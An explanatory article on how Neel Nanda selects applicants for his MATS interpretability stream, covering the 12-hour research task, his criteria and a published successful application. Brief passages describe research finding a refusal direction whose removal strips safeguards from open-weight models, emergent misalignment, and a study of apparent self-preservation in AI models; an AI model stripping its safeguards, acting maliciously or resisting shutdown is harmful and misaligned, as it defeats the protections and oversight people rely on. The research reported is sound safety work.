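# How Neel Nanda judges applicants to his MATS interpretability stream: research process and results

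## The MATS fellowship and Nanda's research task

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. A nonprofit runs it, mainly from Berkeley and London, and pays for housing, meals and travel, plus a stipend, which is $6,400 a month for the cohort starting in January 2027. When MATS opened applications for that cohort in August 2026, it reported 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. By its own count, three quarters of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

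The MATS fellowship is divided into streams. Each is run by a mentor or group of mentors and has its own research agenda and selection process. For most streams, MATS first puts applicants through a general application and central evaluations, and mentors then choose among those who remain. Neel Nanda instead asks applicants to his stream to do a small piece of research and send in the result, and he bases his decision largely on that work.

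### Nanda and his field

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He previously worked at the AI developer Anthropic and then independently. According to the MATS page for his stream, *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 scholars and has spent "far too much time" mentoring them.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers are good, and it is hard to tell from those numbers why the model answers as it does. Some of Nanda's own scholars, for example, studied how chat models refuse harmful requests, as they often do. As a model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as points in a space with very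 many dimensions. The scholars found a single direction in that space that governs refusal. Subtracting the part of each activation that lies along that direction largely stops the model from refusing. The finding located something the model computes, and it also showed how easily anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Researchers at Meta later wrote a paper on a fix.

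The field is young, and its basic questions are still in dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which Nanda co-wrote with researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, sets out those questions. From mid-2024, Nanda grew more pessimistic about the older ambition of completely reverse-engineering a network and more hopeful about narrower work with a practical use, such as detecting deception or finding out why a model did something alarming. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith et al., 2025) describes his team's change of course, which matters to anyone choosing a problem for an application to his stream.

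As a result, a project in his stream can study a model without looking inside it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called the chain of thought, and a researcher can learn a good deal by reading that text or by changing it and seeing what happens. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda marvelled that this works on systems people had feared as black boxes, but he also called it "very fragile".

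### Twelve hours on one problem

For the application round that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up of what they had done and learned, which opened with a short executive summary. He allowed up to two additional hours for writing the summary.

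Applicants could choose their own problem. Nanda said he was open to any application that showed strong research skill, but would be more excited by work close to his current interests, and he supplied a long list of suggestions. One question on the list he published for the previous round, in early 2025, was whether a model reaches the same answer to a maths problem if it keeps only the first few lines of its chain of thought and writes the rest again. By keeping more lines each time, an applicant could start to see whether the model had been closing in on the solution all along or had stumbled on it late. Nanda pointed out that small reasoning models, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, would be enough for this sort of study, so a student without a laboratory could do it.

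The 12-hour limit applied only to research. Applicants could spend as long as they liked beforehand on general learning, such as doing tutorials, reading papers and learning the standard software. This made the task feasible for newcomers, who would otherwise have spent most of their 12 hours installing libraries. It also meant that the limit equalised applicants less than it seems to, because someone who had spent the summer on tutorials started well ahead of someone who had read their first paper the week before.

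Nanda also accepted interpretability work that applicants had already done, but held it to a higher standard. Some such adjustment is hard to avoid, since a four-month project would otherwise have an unfair advantage over a two-day one. He wrote that the application takes a while and that people who don't think it sounds fun probably shouldn't do it.

### From about 32 people to about eight

Decisions came on 16 September, 18 days after the deadline. About 32 applicants went on to the exploration phase, a paid five-week online stage from 29 September to 31 October. The first three weeks were part-time, and Nanda let participants decide how to divide their time between reading papers, attending talks, and trying out research projects of a few days with one another. He acknowledged that this suits some people and not others, explaining that he was one person working with more than 30 participants.

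In the last two weeks, which were full-time, participants did a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight people for the research phase, largely based on the sprint results. He therefore uses the 12-hour task only to select people for the exploration phase. Two full-time weeks are roughly 80 hours per person, more than three and a half times the 22 hours allowed for the application.

The research phase lasted 12 weeks, from 5 January to 27 March 2026, in Berkeley. Scholars worked in pairs, and each pair wrote a paper. Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week and gave some help over Slack between meetings. Each pair had 18 hours of meetings with him in total, so the scholars had to do nearly all of the work outside those meetings. Many scholars then stay for an optional extension of three to 12 months. According to Nanda, the typical scholar publishes at least one paper as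 joint first author at a leading machine-learning conference.

Three in four participants in the exploration phase do not continue with Nanda afterwards. He has tried to make the five weeks worthwhile for them too, and reports some success. In MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, five people who left at that point found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. He says the median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These figures are Nanda's own and come from a text meant to attract applicants, though he also warns in it that some participants find the competition very stressful and that the sessions are in the evening UK time, which is inconvenient for people in Asia.

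The pay has varied. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written when the full programme paid $14,400, listed $4,200 for scholars who completed the five weeks as well as the main programme, and $4,800 for those turned away after the five weeks. At the $30 an hour that MATS scholars received in the winter of 2023–24, $4,800 covers 160 hours.

### The rule on language models

Applicants may use language models for anything, including writing the code and the prose, and Nanda strongly recommends doing so. He wants to gauge how well someone will do as a researcher, and researchers in his stream can use these tools. If he banned them, he would be judging applicants under conditions they won't work in later.

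In August 2025, Nanda suggested that applicants use Cursor, an editor with a built-in language model, for code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for everything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a Google model that was free at the time and could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. He had compiled a file of about 600,000 tokens containing the most important documents for interpretability work, and he told applicants to load all of it into Gemini by default. A newcomer could then ask the model about the literature and the software without first knowing where to look. He added that he was not recommending Gemini merely because he worked for Google.

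Applicants are free to use LLMs, but they are responsible for the quality of what they submit. Nanda welcomes a well-written document however it was produced, and rejects one that reads like "LLM slop", the padded, careless text a model produces when nobody edits it. Applicants are also responsible for any bugs a model introduces into their code.

The rule doesn't limit how much of the work a tool may do. The 2025 advice is written for a person who codes with assistance and asks a model questions in a browser, but its wording also covers agents, systems in which the model plans and runs the experiments by itself. With an agent, twelve hours of a person's time could produce many experiments or very few, so the number of results in a write-up would be weaker evidence about the applicant. MATS's August 2026 announcement covers the fellowship as a whole and includes no rule on agents for Nanda's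 stream.

### How the process developed

In August 2022, before he had a stream, Nanda advertised for a research assistant at $50 an hour and planned to judge candidates by their work in a paid trial. Each candidate would pick a concrete research idea and try to make progress on it for ten hours a week over two weeks. The 20-hour total happens to match the current limit.

The two-step arrangement was in place by the winter of 2023–24. Nanda took 30 people into what MATS then called the training phase and moved ten of them on to the research phase, where they were roughly a sixth of a cohort of 63. He based those decisions primarily on a two-week sprint in pairs, as he still did in 2025. The weeks before the sprint were more like a course, with lectures on core techniques, reading groups, and live sessions in which participants watched him do research. There was not enough funding for everyone,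 so 24 trainees received a stipend and another 15 took part without one.

In 2024 Nanda warned applicants that general advice about getting into MATS did not apply to him. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, by an applicant whom twelve other mentors had invited to interview, quotes Nanda's comment that admission to his stream is "heavily based on a work task and doesn't have interviews".

Nanda invited applications three times in 2025. The February call filled the summer 2025 cohort, and the August call filled the one that began in January 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the third call, with a deadline of 23 December and the same approximate numbers as in August, 32 and eight. The exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March 2026 and the research phase from 1 June to 21 August. Ha explained that Nanda's stream opens before the others to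 leave room for the extra five weeks.

The most recent round is for the Winter 2027 cohort (MATS 12.0), whose research phase starts on 19 January 2027, and it still includes the sprint. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now has his own stream, says on the MATS page *Arthur Conmy* that he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda does not end up working with, so participants can also be considered by a second mentor.

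The number of people who attempt the 12-hour task is harder to establish. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the fellowship's admissions data, treats Nanda's process as parallel to the central one and leaves it out of comparisons between streams, although it includes his applicants in the figures for the whole pool. His places are easy to count, and about one in four people who reach the exploration phase gets one. The only rough guide to how selective the first stage is comes from the whole programme in the winter of 2023–24, when individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of applicants.

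### Who gets in

Nanda says he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper, and the people he has admitted have varied backgrounds. In August 2025 he listed the backgrounds of the 33 scholars in his four most recent cohorts. Nine were doctoral students or recent PhD graduates in machine learning, seven were undergraduates, five had been software engineers, three were independent researchers, and three were master's students in machine learning. The other six were a physics PhD student, a machine learning postdoc, a neuroscience postdoc, two quantitative traders, and a former entrepreneur.

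Prior experience of interpretability appears to matter less than one might expect. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had very little. He reports that by the middle of the programme, some of the five had helped to explain emergent misalignment and *MIT Technology Review* had interviewed them about it. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave maliciously in general. Others of the five had worked on new ways of interpreting reasoning models.

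The figure shows that applicants don't need a record in interpretability, but people new to the field can still be strong programmers or practised scientists, as several entries on the list of backgrounds suggest. The eight had also completed the exploration phase before Nanda counted them as scholars, so they began the research phase with five weeks of practice and a finished sprint. Applicants can also have a long record without being overqualified. Conmy and Josh Engels each had several interpretability papers before they joined, and both told Nanda that he had still added a fair amount of value. By August 2025, seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. One of them, Conmy, led applied interpretability at Google DeepMind and reported to Nanda. Two more former scholars led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

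## What Nanda looks for and why

Nanda has to judge applicants by their 12 hours of work, since credentials don't decide who gets in. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, the public summary of his August 2025 call, he says he values clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. He describes the work as identifying a hypothesis about a model, gathering evidence for and against it, and writing up the evidence and analysis clearly.

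His application document has a longer tab headed "What does a good application look like?". The list of six qualities and the remarks below on what he wants from an application come from the public summary. The descriptions of each quality in practice come mostly from his essays on how to do research. He wrote the essays as advice for people entering the field, so they indicate his standards but don't show how he scores applications.

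### The six qualities in a short project

An exercise that Nanda gives beginners illustrates these qualities. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model, and takes the difference between the average activations on the two sets, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the small model's activations while it writes should make the text more cheerful, and another language model can score how happy each passage seems. Suppose an applicant submits a similar project and reports that the score went up.

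Nanda wants applicants to be pragmatic from the start. He tells them to "start by doing the obvious thing", which here means talking to the model, varying the prompt and reading its responses. He once supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in leading AI models that started this way, and the researchers never needed a more complex method. He also warns applicants that they can easily waste effort on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate concepts, when a simpler method would do as well or better. MATS describes his approach on his stream's page as "whatever is the right tool for the job". In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his own team now ties its research to proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems it cares about.

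The rising happiness score doesn't yet show that the steering vector is useful. Nanda wants the vector compared with a baseline, meaning whatever people would otherwise have done, which for steering he says is changing the system prompt. If adding "be cheerful" to the prompt raises the score more than the vector does, the vector is the worse tool, though it may still reveal something about how the model represents mood. He also warns researchers against tuning their own method carefully while leaving the baseline untuned.

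Scepticism also means looking for duller explanations. Perhaps any large change to the activations would have affected the score, in which case a random vector of the same size would too. Nanda gives the real example of RMU, a technique for making a model unlearn things. Its inventors believed that it depended on finding a meaningful direction in the activations, but later researchers found that it worked by adding a vector so large that it broke the model, and that a random one performed just as well. He says one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation that the authors didn't test.

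Nanda often treats truth-seeking and scepticism as a single habit, but truth-seeking also covers what a researcher chooses to report. An applicant writing up the steering project honestly would include randomly chosen passages as well as the most striking ones, separate their predictions from explanations they came up with afterwards, and say if the vector did worse than the baseline. Nanda thinks badly of people who make their results look better than they are, and he respects those who publish careful negative results.

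Nanda uses "taste" to mean "choosing interesting problems and making good decisions". One such decision is when to give up on an approach or a problem. For practice projects of one to five days, he suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it is fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Two hours is a sixth of the time an applicant has. He also warns against switching so often that nothing gets a proper try.

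Technical skill includes working quickly and catching errors that produce no error message. Nanda thinks a researcher who is exploring should make a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick. An example of a silent error is giving a chat model text in the wrong format. This may make the model only slightly worse, which is hard to notice and can spoil every later result. Comparing the model's scores with those its developer published is a sanity check for this.

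After days of work on a problem, applicants find it hard to write clearly for a reader who is new to it. Nanda expects readers to remember a few sentences at most, so he advises building a paper around one to three specific claims and putting the most effort into the parts people read first. He tells applicants not to rush the write-up.

Nobody can do all of this thoroughly in 12 hours. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what to do, which would leave an applicant less than six hours for careful testing. He accepts less thorough evidence for side claims, so the applicant has to work out which check the main claim depends on and run it.

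### Process and results

Nanda judges applicants on both their research process and their results. He asks them to show what progress they made as well as what they learned, and calls applications that surprise him with something new and cool "fantastic". His ideal application is "one that teaches me something new", so an applicant who reasoned impeccably towards a conclusion that everyone in the field already accepted would fall short of it.

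Nanda takes a broad view of what counts as new. In his advice on writing papers, he asks whether the results should change the probabilities he assigns to propositions he cares about. A rigorous, large-scale replication of a shaky finding passes this test, as does a negative result for an idea that had looked promising or a good-quality failure to replicate a popular paper. He acknowledges that many reviewers seem to disagree.

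Nanda also learns very little from a demonstration that a standard method works in a standard setting if it was almost certain to work there. He says such papers don't interest him. An applicant with a positive result can therefore teach him less than one whose idea failed.

Nanda points out that a project can fail because the idea was wrong, but also because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky, and that readers of a negative result can't tell which without some evidence of competence. In the steering project, for example, an unchanged happiness score would have meant little if the applicant had tried the vector at only one strength, because a steered model behaves very differently at different strengths. Readers could have learned something about the model from the failure if the applicant had tried a wide range of strengths and also shown that their code could reproduce a known steering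 result.

Nanda wants to learn something from an applicant's results, and he has to look at how the applicant worked to know whether to believe them. This makes the research process and the results hard to judge separately.

### Why he looks at the work

Nanda says he set such a demanding task because he cares about being meritocratic. He tries to assess an applicant's potential, "not just what you've already done". That doesn't rule out considering achievements, and he relies on them when he has little else to go on. He told 80,000 Hours that strangers who email him should say what is most impressive about them, because he gets more email than he can answer and has to prioritise quickly. He called this "incredibly noisy and annoying". Even in an email, he often finds it more interesting that someone contributed to a useful software library than that they belong to a particular lab, and a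 good question can also catch his attention. He learns far more from a 12-hour project than from an email, so he has less need of credentials.

In *My research process*, Nanda defines research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. He says it combines gut feeling, technical understanding, a sense of which questions in the field matter, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. He thinks talent plays a part but that people mostly learn taste, which he compares to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to find out whether the project idea was good.

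Each outcome is also hard to interpret. Nanda advises researchers to ask whether a success or failure came down to "luck, execution, or a fundamental judgment call". He is writing about how people learn from their own projects, but anyone judging an applicant has the same difficulty. Two applicants may choose equally sensible problems, but only one may happen to get a clean answer in 12 hours. The smaller decisions are better evidence of taste than the outcome, because a single project contains many of them and a reader can ask whether each made sense given what the applicant knew at the time.

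Nanda calls taste a key differentiator he looks for, yet he tells newcomers that lacking it is completely normal and that they should "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. His list of suggested problems lets applicants do that. His account of supervision helps explain why he can be relaxed about taste. He writes that it takes a long time to gain but very little time to use, and that his main role is to lend scholars his own while they develop theirs. He can tell a pair in a weekly meeting that they are heading for a dead end, but he can't be there every day to question their results. This suggests that a dull choice of problem should hurt an application less than careless checking, although he doesn't rank the six qualities in his public summary.

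Careless checking matters so much to Nanda because researchers fool themselves easily. He estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. In September 2025 he was also sure that at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two was substantially false.

Those are impressions, but he also cites figures from psychology on p-values. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, and the usual threshold for publication is .05. Gordon and colleagues (2021) looked at 103 attempts to replicate published findings. Findings with a p-value of .005 or less replicated 74% of the time, but those between .005 and .05 replicated only 28% of the time. Nanda tells people doing exploratory work to be sceptical of any result with a p-value of .001 or more, because there are so many hypotheses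 they could have tested.

Nanda thinks people can't fix a lack of scepticism by resolving to be more careful, because from the inside it "just feels like doing research", so he recommends routines. Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher can set a five-minute timer and list the ways it could be false, or imagine an obnoxious sceptic who refuses to believe any of it. They can also ask a language model to criticise the work, preferably while pretending that someone else wrote it, since models' feedback tends to flatter the user. A person who already has these habits is likely to show them even in a rushed project.

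Nanda also warns against doubting too much too early. Believing something false for a while does little harm if the researcher keeps testing it, and researchers who won't explore what an unproven idea implies will struggle to design good experiments.

### An example with invented numbers

Nanda could learn more about an applicant from a good check than from a positive result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are strong and 900 are weak. Before reading anything, a judge should give each applicant a 10% chance of being strong.

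Suppose 40% of strong applicants get a positive result, and 20% of weak ones do too, because some problems are easy and some people are lucky. Then 40 strong applicants and 180 weak ones have positive results. If the judge knows only that an applicant got a positive result, the chance that the applicant is strong is 40 in 220, or 18%.

Suppose 100 applicants are strong and 900 are weak, and 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones include a well-chosen check of their main claim. Then 80 strong applicants and 180 weak ones include such a check, so an applicant who includes one has an 80 in 260, or 31%, chance of being strong.

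How much each piece of evidence raises the odds that an applicant is strong depends on the ratio between the two rates. Those odds start at 1 to 9. Strong applicants are twice as likely as weak ones to have a positive result, so a positive result alone raises the odds to 2 to 9. They are four times as likely to have the check, so the check alone raises the odds to 4 to 9.

An applicant without a positive result still has an 8% chance of being strong, barely less than at the start, but one without a good check has only a 3% chance.

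More than two thirds of the applicants with a good check are weak, even though a good check is the better signal. This is consistent with Nanda's admission that his assessments are "still super noisy".

### Objections to judging the process

Ignoring results would be a mistake, given the same numbers. If results and checks are independent among strong applicants and among weak ones, an applicant who has both has a 47% chance of being strong, compared with 31% based on the check alone. A rare enough result could be stronger evidence than the check. If 5% of strong applicants and 0.5% of weak ones found something truly surprising, an applicant who did would have a 53% chance of being strong.

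Nanda's advice is consistent with this. When he writes about what employers look for, he calls a track record of finished projects the best signal of research skill. Luck matters less over several projects than in one. He welcomes surprises but warns that an exciting result is more likely than usual to be wrong and needs more checking, because most true results are unexciting and a fair number of false ones are exciting.

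A more serious problem is that applicants can learn what a good process looks like and imitate it. Nanda publishes his criteria, his research advice and examples of successful write-ups. In the invented example, the check is good evidence only because few weak applicants (20%) include one. If 40% did, it would be no better evidence than a positive result. If 50% did, an applicant with a check would have only a 15% chance of being strong. Language models make imitation easier, since they can suggest a baseline or draft a paragraph on limitations in seconds.

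Nanda describes hiring as a somewhat adversarial setting in which managers have to rely on signals that are hard to fake. Anyone can add a random vector to a steering project because a guide recommends it, but to notice that the happy prompts all happen to be longer than the sad ones, an applicant has to read the data, which Nanda calls a fantastic use of time. He also thinks well of papers that discuss a limitation and give a nuanced partial answer to it, which takes more understanding than listing limitations does.

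Nanda also hopes applicants will imitate some of the practices he recommends. He says he designed the application to be useful to people whatever the outcome. An applicant who reads his advice, runs the right control and drops a claim that fails it has done what a good researcher does, wherever the idea came from. Imitation should worry him when an applicant writes careful-sounding prose about checks they ran badly or didn't understand.

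An applicant's research process is hard to judge because Nanda sees it mostly through the applicant's own account. The application steps in his public summary don't include an interview, where he could ask why someone chose one experiment over another. A careful researcher who writes badly may look careless, and a fluent writer can make muddled work seem logical. His advice to compress the work into a few claims makes the process harder to judge, since the dead ends and changes of mind that show an applicant's judgement are among the easiest things to cut.

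Nanda replies that writing is part of research. He argues that work matters only if people read and understand it, and he has often properly understood a project only after writing it up. This is a good reason to mark down an unclear application, but it doesn't help him tell real reasoning from a tidy reconstruction. Other parts of his advice do, because a reader can check them without taking the author's word. He asks researchers to include randomly selected examples, keep track of which claims came before the results, and share their code where practical.

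Outsiders can't tell how often his criteria pick the right people, because *MATS fellow selection* leaves his stream out of its comparisons between streams. The sprint gives Nanda a second, longer look at the people he admits, but anyone he wrongly turns away has to apply again. His August 2025 call included a summary of changes for people who had applied before.

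## A successful application and what other applicants report

J Rosser applied to Nanda's stream in December 2025 and got in. When Nanda opened applications for MATS 12.0 the following year, Rosser published the whole submission as *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*, along with a logbook and a list of regrets. The logbook makes the application unusually useful to study because it records false starts that finished write-ups normally leave out.

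Nanda admitted Rosser to the exploration phase. Rosser and Dohun Lee later published a post on how models acquire undesirable traits, describing work done largely in that phase under Nanda and Josh Engels. It isn't clear whether Rosser went on to the research phase. Nanda hasn't published his reasons for admitting Rosser, and they can't be inferred from the submission, which has both real strengths and plain mistakes.

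### The question Rosser chose

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few parts from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each part. Each part is called a latent, and its value is zero on most text and rises above zero, or "fires", when a particular pattern appears. An influence function estimates how much a measured quantity would change if one training document had been given slightly more weight during training.

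Researchers lack good ways to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Nanda, called a major bottleneck. One known problem is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small autoencoder is spread over several narrower latents in a larger one. Rosser wanted to know which training documents cause this.

Rosser used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a ready-made autoencoder with 16,384 latents, applied to the model's layer 3 activations. The documents came from the Pile, a large public collection of text, which Rosser treated as the autoencoder's training data.

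### The three experiments

In the first experiment, Rosser looked for pairs of latents that might be one concept split in two. Each latent has a direction in the model's activation space, which the autoencoder uses to turn latents back into activations. Rosser measured how closely two latents' directions align (their cosine similarity), how strongly their activations correlate across 1,000 documents, and how often they fire together, then combined the three into a "merge score". The 16,384 latents form about 134 million possible pairs.

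Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of latents, labels latent 10166 as a repeated letter "t" after an apostrophe and latent 12675 as negative sentiment. Rosser read the text and found that both fire on words like "can't" and "won't", a similarity that the labels alone don't make clear.

In the second experiment, Rosser looked for the documents that had shaped a single latent. For each of 20 latents, Rosser ranked 10,000 documents by influence and compared the top 200 with the 200 documents on which the latent fired most strongly. The comparison used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.468 ± 0.190, which corresponds to about 128 shared documents.

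In the third experiment, Rosser returned to splitting and compared the 25 pairs of latents with the highest merge scores to 25 random pairs. For each pair, Rosser used the influence function to estimate which of 1,000 documents pushed the two latents' directions together and which pulled them apart. Rosser kept the top 100 of each kind and gave documents a coactivation score, which is 1 if both latents fire equally and 0 if only one fires. The natural prediction is that both latents fire on the documents that push them together. Rosser tested a hypothesis about the coactivation scores and reported no evidence for it.

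Rosser read individual documents, with mixed results. For one pair, the document that pushed hardest towards merging made both latents fire on the same double hyphens, while the one that pushed hardest the other way made them fire on different words. For a second pair, only the documents that pushed towards merging made sense. A third pair fired on the first and second digits of dates in both kinds of document, so there was no difference to explain. Rosser found hardly any pattern in the random pairs, whose latents often barely fired.

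### How much the overlap means

Rosser compared 0.468 with a chance level of about 0.02, but the correct level is about 0.01. A random list of 200 contains 2% of the 10,000 documents, so two random lists share about four documents and together cover 396, which gives an overlap of 4/396. The measured overlap is therefore about 46 times the chance level, not 23, so the mistake made the result look weaker than it was.

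But chance is too easy a baseline. Rosser warned that the method was partly circular, because the documents on which a latent fires most strongly helped define what the influence function measured and were then used to judge its output. Rosser told readers to be "very skeptical" and added that the overlap might fall with more than 10,000 documents.

Another reason to expect a high overlap is that if a latent doesn't fire on a document, training on that document has little direct effect on the weights that control when the latent fires, so the document is unlikely to rank as influential. According to the logbook, the first version of the code also replaced the autoencoder's real training loss with the sum of the squared latent activations. If the final version did the same, documents with strong activations would have scored highly almost automatically.

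Rosser could have tested for the circularity by splitting the documents in half, defining the measurement on one half and comparing the two lists only on the other. A simple baseline would also have helped, such as ranking documents by how often they contain the words a latent responds to. If that ranking matched the list of strongest activations as well as the influence function did, the influence function would have added little.

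Rosser wrote that the third experiment dealt with the circularity. It does avoid the problem, since the alignment of two directions doesn't depend on a chosen set of documents. However, it tests something different, so it can't show how much of the 0.468 was genuine. It is also the experiment that didn't support Rosser's hypothesis.

### The executive summary and the body

Rosser wrote more confidently in the executive summary than in the rest of the write-up. The summary's first takeaway is that the experiments support the claim that specific documents drive whether features split or merge. Rosser does disclose the circularity there, and says that only some pairs showed patterns a person could interpret, but mentions the failed hypothesis only in the body.

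None of the experiments showed a feature splitting, either. Rosser defined splitting as something that happens between autoencoders of different sizes or from different training runs, but studied one autoencoder from one run, using pairs of similar latents in place of split ones. Rosser also didn't retrain an autoencoder without the supposedly influential documents, which would have been the direct test but far too expensive for this exercise.

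Rosser called the project the first study to trace sparse autoencoders back to their training data. That may be true, but the logbook lists two papers as starting points and records no search for earlier work. *Concept Influence* (2026), which appeared two months later, also combines influence functions with autoencoder latents, but it traces a model's behaviour to that model's training data.

The summary also mistakenly describes documents with positive scores as pulling latents together and those with negative scores as pushing them apart, which is the reverse of the description in the body. Rosser remarked in the logbook that the signs were counterintuitive.

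These faults matter because people read the summary first and may remember little else. Still, Rosser disclosed enough for a reader to find nearly all of them, describing the circularity, reporting the failed hypothesis and including an example that showed nothing. Rosser had also checked the cosine similarity code by exactly reproducing Neuronpedia's published values.

### What the logbook records

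Rosser worked on a Thursday, a Friday and the following Monday. Rosser first asked the language model Claude to do the whole project in one go, which failed. Two hours in, Rosser had written code to find the documents that activate a latent most strongly.

Rosser spent most of the next four hours making two pieces of software work together. The package for computing influence only tracks certain standard kinds of layer, and the autoencoder had none, so Rosser rebuilt part of it. The first result came by hour six. For a latent that responds to the word "short", the most influential documents included articles on short films and short stories. Rosser called this encouraging but remained sceptical.

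On Friday Rosser switched to asking why some latents respond to several unrelated concepts, and guessed that those concepts often appear in the same documents. By hour nine Rosser had dropped the question after realising that the original interest was in splitting and merging. "I think the stress just got to me overnight," Rosser wrote. The detour took about two hours, which is how long Nanda suggests giving an approach when the researcher isn't learning anything from it.

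At hour 11, the third experiment was still a plan. If Rosser had stopped at the 12 hours Nanda suggests, the application would have included some similar pairs of latents and the result about "short", but no completed test of what drives splitting.

Rosser worked around ten of the hours on Monday. Rosser fixed repeated memory errors, built interactive pages for browsing the results, and spent about an hour drafting the write-up with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. At hour 16, Rosser estimated that the project would have taken only five hours so far without the engineering problems. Rosser finished the code for the third experiment at hour 20.

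Rosser had already done some of the writing, and so used the extra time allowed for the executive summary to look at results from a larger run. In the last log entry, at 21.5 hours, Rosser leaves the tidying up for "a less tired J in the morning". Applicants track their own hours, and Rosser was open about this trade, which Nanda could not have learned about from a submission without a log.

Rosser also had advantages that the time limit doesn't capture. Rosser already knew the influence package and ran the experiments on four GH200s, which are expensive Nvidia chips for data centres. A student with a laptop could not have attempted this project, and Rosser still felt short of computing power.

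### Rosser's regrets

Rosser's main regret was having "really overcomplicated" the application. Rosser thought a simpler project would have been better, with a clearer explanation of why the answer mattered and what success would look like. This is close to Nanda's advice, including his warning about sparse autoencoders. Rosser now recommends following up recent projects by Nanda's scholars. Nanda admitted Rosser even though the project was complicated and on a subject he had become less enthusiastic about.

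Rosser also wished for a few quick trials before committing to one idea, such as spending two hours on each of four ideas and continuing with the most promising. That would take eight hours, which leaves enough time for someone who uses all 20 but only four hours for someone who stops at 12. Shorter trials might be enough to catch problems like the one that took up most of Rosser's first day, since package incompatibilities tend to show up early.

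Rosser's third regret was leaving too little time for the write-up. The shortage was worse because Rosser had to install an extension to put equations into Google Docs. Rosser was glad of the logbook because it made the writing easier. Some of its entries, including the warning about circularity, appear almost word for word in the finished document.

The submission is not a reliable template. It is one accepted application that Rosser chose to publish, and there is no rejected application from the same round to compare it with. Rosser's regrets are informed guesses about what would have improved it, and Rosser doesn't report hearing them from Nanda.

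### Other applicants

Few other people have written publicly about applying to Nanda's stream, and no one he rejected on the 12-hour task seems to have done so. The closest account is by Jay Bailey, a software engineer who got as far as the two-week sprint in 2023 and describes it in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*.

Bailey had been through MATS once with other mentors, and asked Nanda whether it was worth applying again. Nanda said he would teach quite different things. In the sprint, Bailey's partner started with a project in mind and was usually a day ahead, partly because of their time zones. After a week the partner was doing most of the work and suggested they each continue alone and submit separately. The partner told Nanda about the split without saying which of them had done more. Bailey struggled on for a couple of days and then gave up, while the partner got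 into the main programme.

Bailey later called the split the best thing that could have happened. If the partner's work had got them both through, Bailey would have faced two more "unproductive and miserable" months of work that didn't suit them. The sprint had shown Bailey that interpretability research was a poor fit, but by then Bailey had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project. Bailey did mostly engineering on that project, and then took a job with the UK government's AI task force.

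This supports Nanda's view that people can benefit from a stage they don't pass. It also shows a weakness of judging people in pairs, since a joint submission from these two would have hidden how unequal their contributions were. But Bailey was writing about the sprint, which admitted participants do, so he says little about what applicants rejected earlier experienced.

A second case is harder to interpret. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, a programmer who publishes code as BorisTheBrave describes several projects from a sabbatical. A commenter mentions that one was a submission to Nanda's stream, probably the one on multiplication, whose code is in a folder labelled "takehome". Earlier research had found that language models add numbers using a kind of trigonometry, and the programmer investigated whether they multiply in a similar way using logarithms.

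The programmer found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, but interfering with it had no significant effect on the model. The programmer also saw no sign of the circular patterns that the earlier work had found for addition. The post reports these results plainly and suggests reasons why multiplication might work differently.

The post doesn't include Nanda's decision, the hours spent or any feedback. Its author joined MATS that year and, according to *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, worked there with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on methods for controlling AI systems. The author also got a public write-up and reusable code out of the application.

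### The cost to people who don't get in

The obvious objection to Nanda's task is that most of the work may come from applicants who get nothing for it. To take an invented figure, if 300 people applied for 32 places, the 268 he turned away would have spent 3,216 hours at 12 hours each, or 5,896 hours if they all used the full 22.

Some applicants also have more trouble making time for the task. Rosser could spend three weekdays on it, including one of about ten hours, which might be impossible for someone with a full-time job or young children. In his August 2025 call, Nanda mentions pay for the exploration and research phases but not for the application. Other routes into MATS also take many hours, but they divide the work into stages, so people rejected early spend less time applying.

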